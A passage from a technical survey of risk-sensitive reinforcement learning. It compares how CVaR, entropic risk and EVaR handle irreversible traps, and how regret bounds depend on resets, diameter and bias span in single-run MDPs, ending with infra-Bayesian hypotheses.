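- In A the return is 0 with probability 1 − p and T otherwise, so the regret is min(1, (1 − p)/τ).
- In B the return is 0 with probability p, so the regret is min(1, p/τ).
- Either p or 1 − p is at least 1/2. If τ is 1/2 or less, the regret in the worse environment is therefore 1, whatever p is.

The coin toss no longer hedges, because it produces a return of 0 half the time and those zeros fill the entire tail that CVaR averages. The learner therefore scores 0 in both environments. A learner that always takes action 1 scores T in A and 0 in B, so it matches the coin toss in B and beats it in A. At larger values of τ, the coin toss still helps a little by limiting the worst-case regret to 1/(2τ), which is 0.625 at τ = 0.8 and falls to the familiar 1/2 at τ = 1.

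The same threshold appears in one-max search, where a seller sees prices one at a time and must accept one without knowing whether a better one will follow. Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, compare the CVaR of a randomised strategy with the result of perfect foresight. When the tail makes up half the outcomes or less, the best deterministic strategy is optimal. They interpret CVaR as giving an adversary limited control over the strategy's random choices. In Heaven or Hell with τ = 1/2, this adversary can discard every favourable coin toss.

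Not every irreversible choice has this threshold. Christianson and colleagues also study ski rental, where a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must decide when to stop renting and buy. Randomising always helps somewhat if the skier can buy at any moment, though the gain shrinks very quickly with τ. If the skier can buy only at the start of a day, randomising stops helping once the tail is small enough. They use CVaR because randomisation improves the average over many problem instances, but someone who faces only a few may not want the variability. The same reason applies to any learner with only one run.

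For entropic risk, the learner chooses correctly in the worse environment with probability at most 1/2. Its return is 0 with probability at least 1/2, so E[exp(−βX)] is at least 1/2 and its entropic risk is at most (log 2)/β, regardless of T. With β = 0.1 this limit is about 6.9, so over 1,000 steps the learner's regret is at least 993 in one of the two environments. If a learner has even odds on A and B and includes the draw of the environment in its risk, it values either action the same as a certain return of about 6.9, out of a possible 1,000.

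A confident prior helps risk-sensitive learners less than it helps a risk-neutral one. With the earlier odds of 99 to 1 for A, a risk-neutral learner's expected loss is 1% of the return. Measured by CVaR, the loss is 20% at τ = 0.05 and 100% at τ = 0.01.

### How unlikely the trap must be

The last example leads to the question of what a learner must achieve when it has some knowledge of its environment but cannot be certain. Suppose that with probability δ the learner falls into a trap on its first step and gets a return of 0, and that otherwise it earns the maximum return, T. The best policy earns T with probability 1.

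With CVaR, the learner loses a share min(1, δ/τ), as it would in a single episode. Average regret vanishes if δ tends to zero as the run gets longer, however slowly. If δ shrinks like 1/√T, total regret grows only like √T/τ. Compared with the risk-neutral case, risk aversion only makes the requirement on δ stricter by a constant factor of 1/τ, which is 20 at τ = 0.05.

Entropic risk at a fixed β is another matter. The learner's score is

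−(1/β) log[δ + (1 − δ) e^(−βT)].

When the run is long, the second term in the brackets is negligible unless δ is extremely small, and the score is about (1/β) log(1/δ). With δ = 0.01, β = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the score is about 46. Making the trap ten times less likely adds only 23. To score half the maximum, the learner would need a trap probability of about e^(−500), or roughly 10⁻²¹⁷. Average regret vanishes only if δ falls essentially as fast as e^(−βT).

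Lengthening the run has the same effect as raising β. If X is the total return divided by the run length T, the entropic risk of the total return at β is T times the entropic risk of X at βT. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, list this dependence on the scale of the rewards as one of the measure's two main limitations, and they define its value at infinite β as the worst possible outcome. A learner with a fixed β therefore comes closer to judging policies only by their worst outcome as the run it plans for gets longer, and in the limit it treats any positive chance of a trap as equivalent to certain ruin.

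Choosing a small β does not avoid this. *On the Convergence of Modified Policy Iteration* (2023) notes that the long-run entropic average tends to the ordinary average as the risk parameter goes to zero, in a setting where the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state. In the trap example, the ordinary long-run average is 1 − δ, but the entropic average is 0 for every positive β, so it does not tend to 1 − δ as β shrinks.

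Gathering evidence safely before acting can help a CVaR learner much more than an entropic one. In one example, the learner can watch a harmless signal for t steps without reward, after which its chance of choosing the trap is e^(−0.1t). Each step of watching removes about a tenth of the remaining danger. With T = 10,000 and τ = 0.05, a CVaR learner should watch for about 99 steps, and its regret is then about 109, or 1.1% of the maximum. The watching time grows only with the logarithm of T. An entropic learner with β = 0.1 should watch for about 5,000 steps. If it stops earlier, the remaining chance of a trap dominates its score, and if it waits longer, it gives up more reward than it gains in safety. Its regret is about half of T however long the run is, even though it can always gather evidence safely before risking the trap.

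### A risk parameter tied to the length of the run

One repair is to let β shrink as the run gets longer, with β = b/T for a fixed b. The learner's score as a share of T is then −(1/b) log[δ + (1 − δ) e^(−b)], which does not depend on T. A small δ again means a small loss, about δ(e^b − 1)/b, and average regret vanishes whenever δ tends to zero. The factor (e^b − 1)/b is the one from the 2021 entropic bound, with b in place of βH. With b = 1 and δ = 0.01, the loss is 1.7%.

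The repair also changes which risks the learner avoids. With a fixed β of 0.1, a coin toss between 0 and 100 is worth 6.9, and so is a coin toss between 0 and 10,000. With b = 1 and a run of 10,000 steps, β is 0.0001. The first coin toss is then worth 49.9, almost its mean, and the second is worth about 3,800. The learner is now nearly indifferent to risks of a fixed size and cautious only about those that are a sizeable share of its lifetime return. That is reasonable if the stakes are shares of a lifetime total, as with an investor's savings, but harder to defend for a machine whose accidents injure people, because an injury is no less serious when the machine was built to last longer.

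Su and colleagues prefer a different fix, entropic value at risk (EVaR). At level α, the EVaR of a return is the largest value, over all β > 0, of its entropic risk minus (1/β) log(1/α). Because this definition takes the maximum over β, EVaR scales with the rewards and nobody has to choose β in advance. They also call EVaR a good approximation to CVaR at the same level.

The approximation is poor for a rare total loss. The table shows what share of the maximum return each measure deducts for a trap of probability δ in a 10,000-step run.

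| Trap probability δ | CVaR, τ = 0.05 | Entropic, β = 0.1 | Entropic, β = 1/T | EVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.8% | 15.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 99.5% | 1.7% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.02% | 40% |
| 0.000001 | 0.002% | 98.6% | 0.0002% | 26% |

EVaR tends to the full return as δ tends to zero, so a no-regret guarantee is still conceivable. But the loss shrinks only as log(1/α)/log(1/δ). A learner that reduced its chance of ruin to one in a million would still have a regret of about a quarter of the run.

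### Risk over the whole run or risk at every step

A trap that can occur only at the first step is an unusually simple case. More often, a machine runs a small risk of permanent failure at every step, and then it matters whether the designer applies CVaR once to the whole run's return or at each step.

Suppose the chance of permanent failure is 0.001 per step, the run lasts 100 steps, and the return is 1 if the machine survives and 0 if it doesn't. The machine survives with probability 0.999^100, or 0.905. At τ = 0.05 the static CVaR, computed once for the whole run, is 0, because failures make up 9.5% of outcomes and so fill the worst 5%. The iterated CVaR loses 0.001/0.05, or 2%, of its value at each step, which leaves 0.98^100, or about 0.133.

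In the earlier example of a machine with a backup, the order was reversed, with a static value of 0.95 and an iterated value of 0. Xu and colleagues write that the step-by-step version "tends to" lead to more conservative actions, and the two examples show why this isn't always true. Each version of CVaR equals a mean return under probabilities that an adversary has distorted. The adversary can make any complete course of events up to 20 times (1/τ) as likely in the static version, and any single transition up to 20 times as likely in the iterated version.

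Ruin in the backup example requires two unlikely failures in a row, so the step-by-step adversary can multiply its probability by 400, which makes ruin certain, while the static adversary can multiply it only by 20. In the 100-step example, one unlucky step is enough. The total failure probability is 9.5%, and the static adversary can make failure certain because it can multiply that probability by up to 20. The step-by-step adversary can raise the chance of failure at each step only from 0.1% to 2%, so some runs still survive.

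In long runs, the static CVaR no longer distinguishes good policies from bad ones. With a failure chance of 0.001 per step, it is exactly 0 in any run of 52 steps or more. Doubling that chance to 0.002 lowers the probability of surviving 100 steps from 0.905 to 0.819, but the static CVaR is 0 in both cases, so a learner that maximised it would have no reason to prefer the safer machine. The iterated value falls from 0.133 to 0.017, so a learner that maximised that value would prefer the safer machine.

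The iterated measure also has a defect, which is more serious when the subject is traps. Suppose a broken machine earns nothing but has an even chance of repair at each step, after which it earns 1 per step forever. Over 1,000 steps, its expected return is 998 and its static CVaR at τ = 0.05 is about 994, but its iterated CVaR is 0. The chance of staying broken is well over 5% at each step, so the measure counts only that outcome every time. By this measure, a breakdown that lasts two steps on average is as bad as a trap. Su and colleagues mention a related problem, that the nested CVaR of total reward can be unbounded even when every policy is sure to end the run eventually. If the broken machine earned −1 per step until its repair and the run had no time limit, its iterated CVaR would be minus infinity.

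The batch measure of Ruszczyński and Zhang is milder in both cases. With the worse of two draws at each step, the 100-step machine scores 0.999^200, or 0.819, and the broken one scores about 996. Entropic risk avoids the choice between static and iterated versions because the two agree. According to Su and colleagues, it is the only measure with this property among those that depend only on the distribution of returns, with the mean and the worst case as its extremes. But under entropic risk, the trap probability has to be exponentially small.

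### Published results for a single run

No published regret bound appears to cover CVaR or entropic risk of the total return in a single MDP run without resets. The closest results concern either a different type of problem or the risk of a quantity other than the total return.

Theorists have such results for bandits, which contain no traps, but even there most of the results use a sum. As *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains, the usual definition of regret compares the risk of each chosen action with that of the best action and adds up the differences, as in the episodic formula. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) points out that limiting the variance across many runs need not limit the variability within one run.

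Some bandit papers do measure risk over the run itself. *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016) scores the whole sequence of rewards by its mean and variance and proves that worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for a risk-neutral learner. Under this measure, exploration itself adds risk. If one action always gives a reward of 0.4 and another always gives 0.6, neither has any variance, but a run that tries both does. *Decision Variance in Online Learning* (2018) takes a similar approach and finds that two natural algorithms have linear regret in the worst case. For learners that follow expert advice instead, Christianson and colleagues cite a proof by Even-Dar and colleagues that rules out sublinear regret for the mean-variance measure and for the Sharpe ratio, a standard ratio of return to risk. Measuring risk over a single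 run can therefore make regret grow faster even when there are no traps.

For MDPs, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) applies CVaR to the learner's uncertainty about the environment. The learner holds a probability distribution over possible models and values each action by its average over the least favourable fraction τ of that distribution. Its underestimate of the true value shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. But the learner works in episodes, and the regret bound for MDPs concerns ordinary expected return. In Heaven or Hell with even odds, this learner would value both actions at 0 for any τ up to 1/2, so it would have no basis for choosing between them.

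Two other papers do follow a single trajectory, but they apply CVaR to the reward or cost of one typical step. *Burning RED* (2024) uses the distribution of per-step rewards that a policy produces in the long run. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, do the same with costs and prove that their algorithm's estimates keep up with the changing policy. They also prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if it comes close enough to one sufficiently late in the run. These convergence results don't bound the learner's losses along the way. Wang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can't distinguish isolated bad steps from clustered ones if both are equally frequent overall. For example, a machine that fails for one step in twenty would score the same as one that fails for 1,000 consecutive steps in every 20,000.

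Both papers also assume conditions that make the long-run distribution the same from every starting state, so a learner can't end up permanently in a worse part of the environment. Single-run theorems without risk aversion make similar assumptions. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026), which evaluates policies by their worst case over a set of models, proves its learning guarantee for weakly communicating models. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) describes a learner whose state "is never reset" and makes an assumption that explicitly rules out getting trapped in a bad state.

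## Does assuming that every state can be reached again remove the problem?

The standard theory of learning in a single run replaces the reset with the assumption that every state can be reached again. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) used this assumption to derive a regret bound in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. They define the *diameter* D of an MDP as the smallest number such that, for any pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. Communicating MDPs are those with a finite diameter.

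Their learner is risk-neutral. The *gain* is the best long-run average reward per step, and regret after T steps is T times the gain minus the reward collected. With S states and A actions, their algorithm UCRL2 has regret of at most order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(DSAT).

### The diameter in place of the reset

UCRL2 explores by optimism, as the episodic algorithms do. It works out which MDPs are compatible with its observations so far, picks the one with the highest gain, and follows the best policy for that MDP. Once it has roughly doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, it repeats the calculation without resetting the environment.

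In the proof, the diameter D limits the loss from misjudging where an action leads, which can leave the learner in a worse state than it expected. With rewards between 0 and 1, two states differ in value by at most the average number of steps the learner needs to get from the worse one to the better one, and that average is at most D. In the episodic proofs, the reset limits the same loss to the episode length H.

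Suppose the bad state s₂ in Kosoy's two-state world is no longer permanent, and the learner escapes it with probability q on each step. The escape takes 1/q steps on average, so the diameter D is 1/q. More generally, any state that the learner can leave with probability at most q per step makes D at least 1/q. The next table uses 10 states and 5 actions and omits constants and logarithms. Its last two columns give the run length at which each bound drops below T, the regret of a learner that earns no reward.

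| Escape probability q | Diameter, at least | Upper bound informative after | Lower bound below T after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 50,000 steps | 500 steps |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 million steps | 5,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 million steps | 50,000 steps |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 5 × 10¹⁴ steps | 50 million steps |
| 0 | Infinite | Never | Never |

Average regret eventually vanishes for any q above zero. But the wait grows with the square of 1/q under the upper bound, and at least in proportion to 1/q for any algorithm in the worst case. The table also omits constants, and a constant of 34 in the upper bound multiplies the waiting time by more than a thousand. As q shrinks, the bound therefore becomes useless well before q reaches zero and the mistake becomes permanent.

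The problem lies in the environment as well as in the proof. If q = 1/T, a learner that enters s₂ at the start of a run of T steps can expect to spend about 63% of the run there. The MDP is communicating and the theorem applies, but for a run of that length s₂ is nearly as bad as a trap. Knowing that an environment is communicating is of little use without some idea of its diameter.

### A finite number that hides the trap

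Later theorists replaced the diameter with the *bias span*. This is the largest difference in total reward between two starting states under the best policy, after subtracting the long-run average reward at every step. The span never exceeds the diameter, and it can be finite when the diameter is infinite. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* compares the resulting algorithms. The best possible rate is √(span × SAT), and in 2024 Boone and Zhang published the first computationally practical algorithm to reach it without knowing the span in advance. But the algorithm is guaranteed to match that rate only after span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps. With a span of 10, 10 states and 5 actions, that is about 10⁶⁴ steps.

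The 2026 paper reduces this to roughly span × S³A, or 50,000 steps in the same example, for a learner that knows the span. Its bound is also smaller when the environment has little randomness, and in a deterministic MDP the regret is nearly constant regardless of the run's length.

This last result doesn't guarantee almost no regret in Kosoy's original world, even though that world is deterministic, because average-reward bounds of this kind need a structural assumption such as communication. The bias span shows why. With an escape probability of q, the span of the two-state world is 1/q, the same as the diameter, and it grows without limit as q shrinks. At q = 0, however, the span drops to 0, because s₁ then has a long-run average of 1 and s₂ has an average of 0, and subtracting each state's own average leaves nothing. A bound proportional to the square root of the span would then give zero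 regret, even though one wrong action reduces the long-run average reward from 1 to 0.

Requiring the MDP to be at least *weakly communicating* rules this out. The states of such an MDP fall into two groups. The learner can get from any state in the first group to any other state in that group. The second group, which may be empty, contains states that the learner eventually leaves for good under any policy. A weakly communicating MDP may therefore contain irreversible steps, but none of them lowers the best long-run average, which is the same from every state. Kosoy's world with a permanent s₂ fails the condition because a learner can stay in s₁ forever by always taking the safe action, but can never return to s₁ from s₂.

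The paper first bounds Liu and Su's γ-regret, then sets γ = 1 − 1/T to bound ordinary average-reward regret. This works because the two benchmarks are close in a weakly communicating MDP.

### States that the learner can never reach

In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) study MDPs with infinite diameter, and they claim in the abstract that efficient learning is possible in any finite MDP without prior knowledge. They focus on states that can never be reached, rather than on traps. Such states arise because programmers often define a state space by listing every combination of variables, including combinations that can never occur. In the video game Breakout, a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture, but no sequence of moves can produce it from a full wall. In a standard taxi simulation,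 100 of the 500 states are unreachable.

UCRL, an optimistic learner, has linear regret when some states are unreachable. It assigns the maximum reward to every state it has never seen and treats a route there as possible until the evidence rules it out. The evidence never fully does, so UCRL keeps looking for the route. In the taxi experiment, its regret grew linearly when the unreachable states were included, but not when Fruit and colleagues removed them.

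After t steps, their algorithm, TUCRL, assumes that an action can't lead from a given state to anywhere new if it has tried the action there more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching a new state. With S = 10 states, A = 5 actions and t = 1,000,000 steps, the threshold is about 141 trials. The threshold rises with t, so TUCRL occasionally reconsiders actions it had ruled out, which adds a small jump to its regret each time. The regret bound is of order D√(ΓSAT) plus a start-up loss of order D²S³A. In the main term, D and S cover only the part of the MDP that communicates, and Γ is the largest number of next states that an action there can have.

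The guarantee depends on where the learner starts. In the general multichain case, Fruit and colleagues assume that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Other states don't matter because the learner never visits them. Kosoy's world and Heaven or Hell both violate this assumption, so the guarantee for "any finite MDP" covers only the part of an MDP in which nothing is irreversible. Fruit and colleagues say their assumption is common in practice, citing problems with a resetting distribution, such as episodic ones. They leave open the case of a learner that starts in a transient state, so the theorem doesn't cover even a harmless one-way step.

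Optimism would lead an algorithm into a trap. Suppose the safe action in Kosoy's world gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. Once the upper confidence bound on that reward falls below 1, UCRL or TUCRL takes the other action, which it has never tried and which might give a reward of 1.

Fruit and colleagues also prove an impossibility result, and it too concerns missed opportunities. A learner starts in state x, where one action leads to a better state y with an unknown probability ε. If ε is positive, the best plan is to keep trying that action until it works, for a long-run average of 1. If ε is zero, the best plan is to use the other action, for an average of 1/2. They prove that no algorithm can do both of the following:

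- For every positive ε, bring regret below T/6 after a number of steps that is at most polynomial in 1/ε.
- For ε = 0, keep regret to a power of log T.

Failed attempts never prove that ε is zero. Suppose the learner makes only log T attempts in T steps, to keep its loss logarithmic if ε = 0. In a million steps it makes about 14 attempts. If ε is 0.01, all 14 fail with probability 0.87, and the learner then loses half a unit of reward per step. It would need about 10⁴³ steps to make 100 attempts on this schedule. When ε is zero, TUCRL's regret grows like √T.

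In this example the learner loses a fraction of a unit of reward on each attempt, and it can make as many attempts as it likes. If there is a trap, a single attempt can make it lose reward for the rest of the run.

### Low regret requires repeated visits to bad places

Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, determine how small regret can be in a particular communicating MDP for a learner that must also do well in every other MDP of the class. Earlier work had mostly answered this only for *ergodic* MDPs, in which every policy keeps returning to every state. In a communicating MDP, some policy does this, but others may not.

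Their lower bound requires the learner to keep collecting information about inferior regions, on the order of log T times over T steps. The learner must also visit every optimal region more often than that, including regions it could ignore without losing any reward. Both are necessary because the class always contains another MDP that fits the observations but has a better neglected region than the data suggest. They also prove that computing the bound for a given MDP is hard in general.

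Log T only doubles between a thousand steps and a million, but it never stops growing. A learner with this kind of guarantee therefore keeps going back to bad places for as long as it runs, much as an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap. Boone and Maillard can require this without contradiction because they assume that every MDP in the class has a finite diameter. In a class that also contains traps, the same exploration would eventually be fatal.

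### Entropic averages and events that almost never happen

Under risk aversion, even a short diameter is not enough. The natural long-run version of entropic risk takes the entropic risk of the total over n steps, divides it by n, and lets n grow. Most of this literature uses costs instead of rewards, so the learner minimizes

J = limit of (1/(λn)) log E[exp(λ × total cost over n steps)].

The parameter λ corresponds to β in the earlier sections.

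Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández (2005), in *A Characterization of the Optimal Risk-Sensitive Average Cost*, give an example with three states, 0, 1 and 2, in which the cost per step equals the number of the state. State 0 is absorbing, so the process incurs no further cost after reaching it. From state 2, the process stays in state 2 with probability ρ² and otherwise moves to state 0. State 1 has two actions. One keeps the process in state 1 with probability ρ and otherwise moves it to state 0, and the other moves it to state 2.

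This example uses ρ = 0.5. From state 1, the first action reaches state 0 after two steps on average, for an expected total cost of 2. Every run ends in state 0, so the ordinary long-run average cost is zero from every starting state. The best entropic averages from states 0, 1 and 2 are also all 0 at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 1 they are 0, 0.307 and 0.614.

The difference comes from runs that stay in state 1 for an extremely long time. The probability of still being there after n steps is 0.5ⁿ, but entropic risk gives a cost of n a weight of e^(λn). At λ = 1, the product is (0.5 × 2.718)ⁿ, or 1.359ⁿ, which grows exponentially at a rate of log 1.359, or 0.307, per step. At λ = 0.5, the product is 0.824ⁿ, which shrinks, so the long runs don't matter. The product grows only when λ is above log 2, or about 0.693. The expected cost of starting in state 1 is only 2, but over 100 steps at λ = 1 the learner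 would accept a guaranteed cost of about 32 to avoid starting there, mostly because of an event with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

Kosoy's world with an escape probability of 0.5 has a diameter of 2. In this example, each step has a cost of 1 in s₂ and 0 in s₁. A second world is the same except that the two actions in s₁ swap roles. Whatever the learner does first, it has a positive probability of breaking down in at least one of the two worlds. In that world, its entropic average at λ = 1 is at least 0.307, because long breakdowns dominate the average, while a learner that knew the right action would have an average of 0. Regret is therefore linear, although the breakdown lasts only two steps on average. For a risk-neutral learner, the same mistake adds only about 2 to the total cost. Because s₂ forces linear regret under the entropic criterion, it now counts as a trap even though it is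 easy to leave.

Keeping λ small avoids this. In the two-state world with escape probability q, the average is 0 from both states as long as λ is below −log(1 − q). For small q, that limit is close to q, which equals 1/D. With a diameter of 1,000, λ must be below about 0.001, which leaves the learner nearly indifferent to moderate risks. Tying β to the length of the run had the same effect.

The literature on entropic averages imposes much the same restriction. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, a solution to the usual optimality equation requires both ergodicity and a risk parameter close enough to zero, though some theorems only imply the limit on the parameter through other conditions. The survey mentions a single exception, models in which the next state doesn't depend on the current one. Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper instead assumed that, under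 every stationary policy, the process is aperiodic and can reach every state from every other. Jaskiewicz (2007), in *Average Optimality for Risk-Sensitive Control with General State Space*, puts no explicit limit on the parameter but requires the process to reach "good states" sufficiently fast. Assuming a communicating MDP is much weaker, because it requires only that some policy can lead back to any given state.

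### The worst possible next state

Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández set no limit on λ. They prove that the best entropic average J\* satisfies a min–max equation:

J\*(x) = minimum over actions a of the maximum of J\*(y), over all states y that can follow x under a.

The equation depends on the transition probabilities only through which states each action can lead to. An action is therefore as bad as the worst state it can lead to, however unlikely that state is. In the three-state example, the first action in state 1 leads to state 0 or back to state 1, and the worse of these has value 0.307. The second action leads to state 2, which has value 0.614. The minimum is 0.307, as it should be.

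The equation isn't enough to calculate J\*, since any constant function satisfies it. The paper therefore adds a second condition, which also takes costs and probabilities into account. A function g on the states meets it if there is another function h such that, in every state x,

e^(λ(g(x) + h(x))) ≥ minimum over a of e^(λC(x,a)) × E[e^(λh(next state))].

Here C(x,a) is the immediate cost, and the minimum is over only those actions whose worst next state has the same value of g as x. Any g that satisfies both conditions is at least as large as J\* at every state. The main theorem is that J\* is the greatest lower bound of all such functions, even in cases like the three-state example at λ = 1, where J\* itself fails the second condition.

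For this theorem, Cavazos-Cadena and Hernández-Hernández assume the *simultaneous Doeblin condition*, which requires that the process reach a single state z from every starting state, under every stationary policy, with the expected number of steps below a fixed bound. In their example, z is state 0. The condition allows an absorbing state only if the process ends up there under every policy. It excludes a trap that a good policy would avoid, because the process could never reach z from inside the trap if z were outside it, or under the good policy if z were inside it. The two-state world with an escape probability of 0.5 meets the condition, with s₁ as z, so the condition doesn't prevent linear regret there.

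The proof of the min–max equation makes no use of the Doeblin condition, so the equation also holds when there are true traps. Suppose that a machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking on its first step, after which it costs 1 per step forever. If it doesn't break, it never costs anything. The worst possible next state has an average of 1, so by the equation the machine's entropic average cost is 1 as well. A direct calculation confirms this. At λ = 1, the entropic cost per step over n steps is approximately

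(1/n) log(1 + 10⁻⁹ eⁿ).

This is about 0.000002 after 10 steps, 0.79 after 100 and 0.98 after 1,000, and it tends to 1. The ordinary average cost is 10⁻⁹.

A temporary breakdown thus affects the entropic average only if λ is large enough, whereas a permanent one always does, because the probability of remaining broken no longer falls as the run gets longer. The next table shows the long-run average cost for a learner already in a state with a cost of 1 per step and escape probability q.

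| Escape probability q | Ordinary average | Entropic, λ = 0.1 | Entropic, λ = 0.5 | Entropic, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.307 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.899 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary average jumps from 0 to 1 when the breakdown becomes permanent, whereas the entropic average rises smoothly towards 1. The smooth rise arguably better describes a state that takes a very long time to leave, but the entropic average is extremely sensitive to the possibility of a trap.

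That sensitivity creates learning problems that a risk-neutral learner doesn't have. Suppose an operator must choose one of two settings for the machine and can't change it later. The first costs 0.5 per step. The second has probability p of immediately and permanently breaking the machine, which costs 1 per step, and otherwise costs nothing. In one environment p is zero, and in the other it is one in a billion. A risk-neutral learner should choose the second setting in both, and its regret is zero. Under the entropic average, the first setting costs 0.5 in both environments, while the second costs 0 if p is zero and 1 if p is positive. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in therefore has a regret of at least 0.5 per step in one of them. Randomizing makes this worse, because any chance of choosing the worse setting for that environment determines the average, so the regret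 is 0.5 per step in both.

Test runs on identical machines would not help much, since no number of trials without a breakdown proves that p is exactly zero. Minimizing the entropic average requires knowing which events are impossible, and observed frequencies cannot establish that.

No one appears to have published a regret bound for a risk-sensitive long-run average. The survey of risk-sensitive criteria lists learning algorithms for the entropic average, including versions of Q-learning and actor-critic methods, but mentions no regret bounds for them.

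### CVaR of a typical step

*Burning RED* and Wang, Cao and colleagues use the other approach to long-run risk, per-step CVaR. The survey attributes this criterion to Xia and Glynn (2022), who assume ergodicity and develop a procedure for improving policies. All three papers rule out permanent mistakes by assumption, but the formula still gives a value when applied to a world with a trap.

The table compares the three long-run averages in four cases. CVaR here covers the costliest 5% of outcomes, and λ is 1.

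| What happens | Ordinary average | Per-step CVaR | Entropic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single cost of 1 million, then nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One breakdown at the start, cost 1 per step, even chance of repair at each step | 0 | 0 | 0.307 |
| An independent 5% chance of a cost of 1 on every step | 0.05 | 1 | 0.082 |
| A one-in-a-billion chance of a cost of 1 forever | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |

Per-step CVaR and the entropic average are sensitive to almost opposite risks. A small loss that recurs on one step in twenty gets the worst possible score under per-step CVaR but a mild one under the entropic average. For a permanent breakdown with a tiny probability, the entropic average is the harsher measure. Per-step CVaR multiplies that probability by at most 20, so it offers little to a designer who worries about rare, permanent failures.

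The first row is the most troubling for safety. Dividing by the length of the run removes any bounded one-time loss, however large, no matter which risk measure is applied first. An accident that injures several people but leaves the machine in working order therefore leaves all three averages unchanged. Communication, ergodicity and the Doeblin condition make no difference, because they concern where the process can go afterwards, and the machine can still reach every state it could before.

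## What does infra-Bayesian theory do about traps?

A finite diameter, ergodicity and the Doeblin condition all restrict the environment. Proofs that use them usually also assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesian theory, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, weakens that assumption. A hypothesis in their theory can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified, and the learner judges it by the worst case it allows.

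Kosoy regards traps as a roughly independent problem that remains open, even though worst-case evaluation sounds like a natural defence against them. Infra-Bayesian guarantees, like classical ones, cover only learnable classes. Worst-case evaluation does change how a learner behaves when it might meet a trap, but the effect depends heavily on how the designer divides the possibilities into hypotheses.

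### Hypotheses that leave things open

A learner can't hold an exact model of a world larger than itself, especially one that contains the learner. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but they do not describe the people around it, who may also react to its earlier actions.

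Low regret within a hypothesis class does not guarantee low regret outside it. Suppose every hypothesis is a bandit and action Y always has a loss one unit higher than action X. A learner plays Y as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X at the first deviation. In any bandit environment it plays Y only about twice on average, so its regret is small. In an environment where the observations always alternate this way, it plays Y forever. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could specify that every second observation is 1 and leave the others unspecified.

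The theory expresses such partial knowledge with a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The expected value under a credal set is the lowest expected value that any of its members gives. If a machine returns 100 when it works and 0 when it breaks, and the chance of breaking is anywhere from 0 to 0.1, its value is 90.

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis M gives each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over the learner's next observation. The action and the observation together determine a reward between 0 and 1. Regret then takes four steps to define:

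- The worst-case value of an action is its lowest expected reward over the distributions in M(a).
- The *maximin value* of M is the worst-case value of the best action.
- An environment is consistent with M if, after every possible history, its distribution for each action a lies in M(a).
- Regret against M over T rounds is T times the maximin value minus the learner's expected total reward, in whichever consistent environment makes this difference largest.

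*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) includes a bandit example that shows how much this differs from ordinary regret. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step in an unknown way. The maximin value is 0.4, from arm 2. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 throughout, a learner that always pulls arm 2 gets an average of 0.3 less per step than it would from arm 1, yet it has no regret against the hypothesis. It also never switches, however well arm 1 does. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward probability once the learner switched.

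Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment. A learner with low regret against all of them earns at least about the highest maximin value among the true ones. If its hypothesis class also contained the precise hypothesis that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, and the class were still learnable, the learner would have to earn close to 0.7 per step in that environment.

The definition of infra-Bayesian learnability is the same as the classical discounted one, except that it measures regret against each hypothesis's maximin value. Appel and Kosoy work with a fixed number of rounds, T, and use the slightly stronger condition that regret grows no faster than T^a for some a < 1.

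### Heaven or Hell as a single hypothesis

An ordinary environment is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis in which every credal set contains just one distribution. The earlier argument therefore applies unchanged if a learner's class contains environments A and B of Heaven or Hell as separate hypotheses. The class is not learnable, and regret is at least T/2 in one of the two environments.

A designer could instead put A, B and all their probabilistic mixtures into one credal set and treat that set as the only hypothesis. For a learner that takes action 1 with probability p, the calculation is short:

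- Its expected return is pT in A and (1−p)T in B. In a mixture, it lies between the two.
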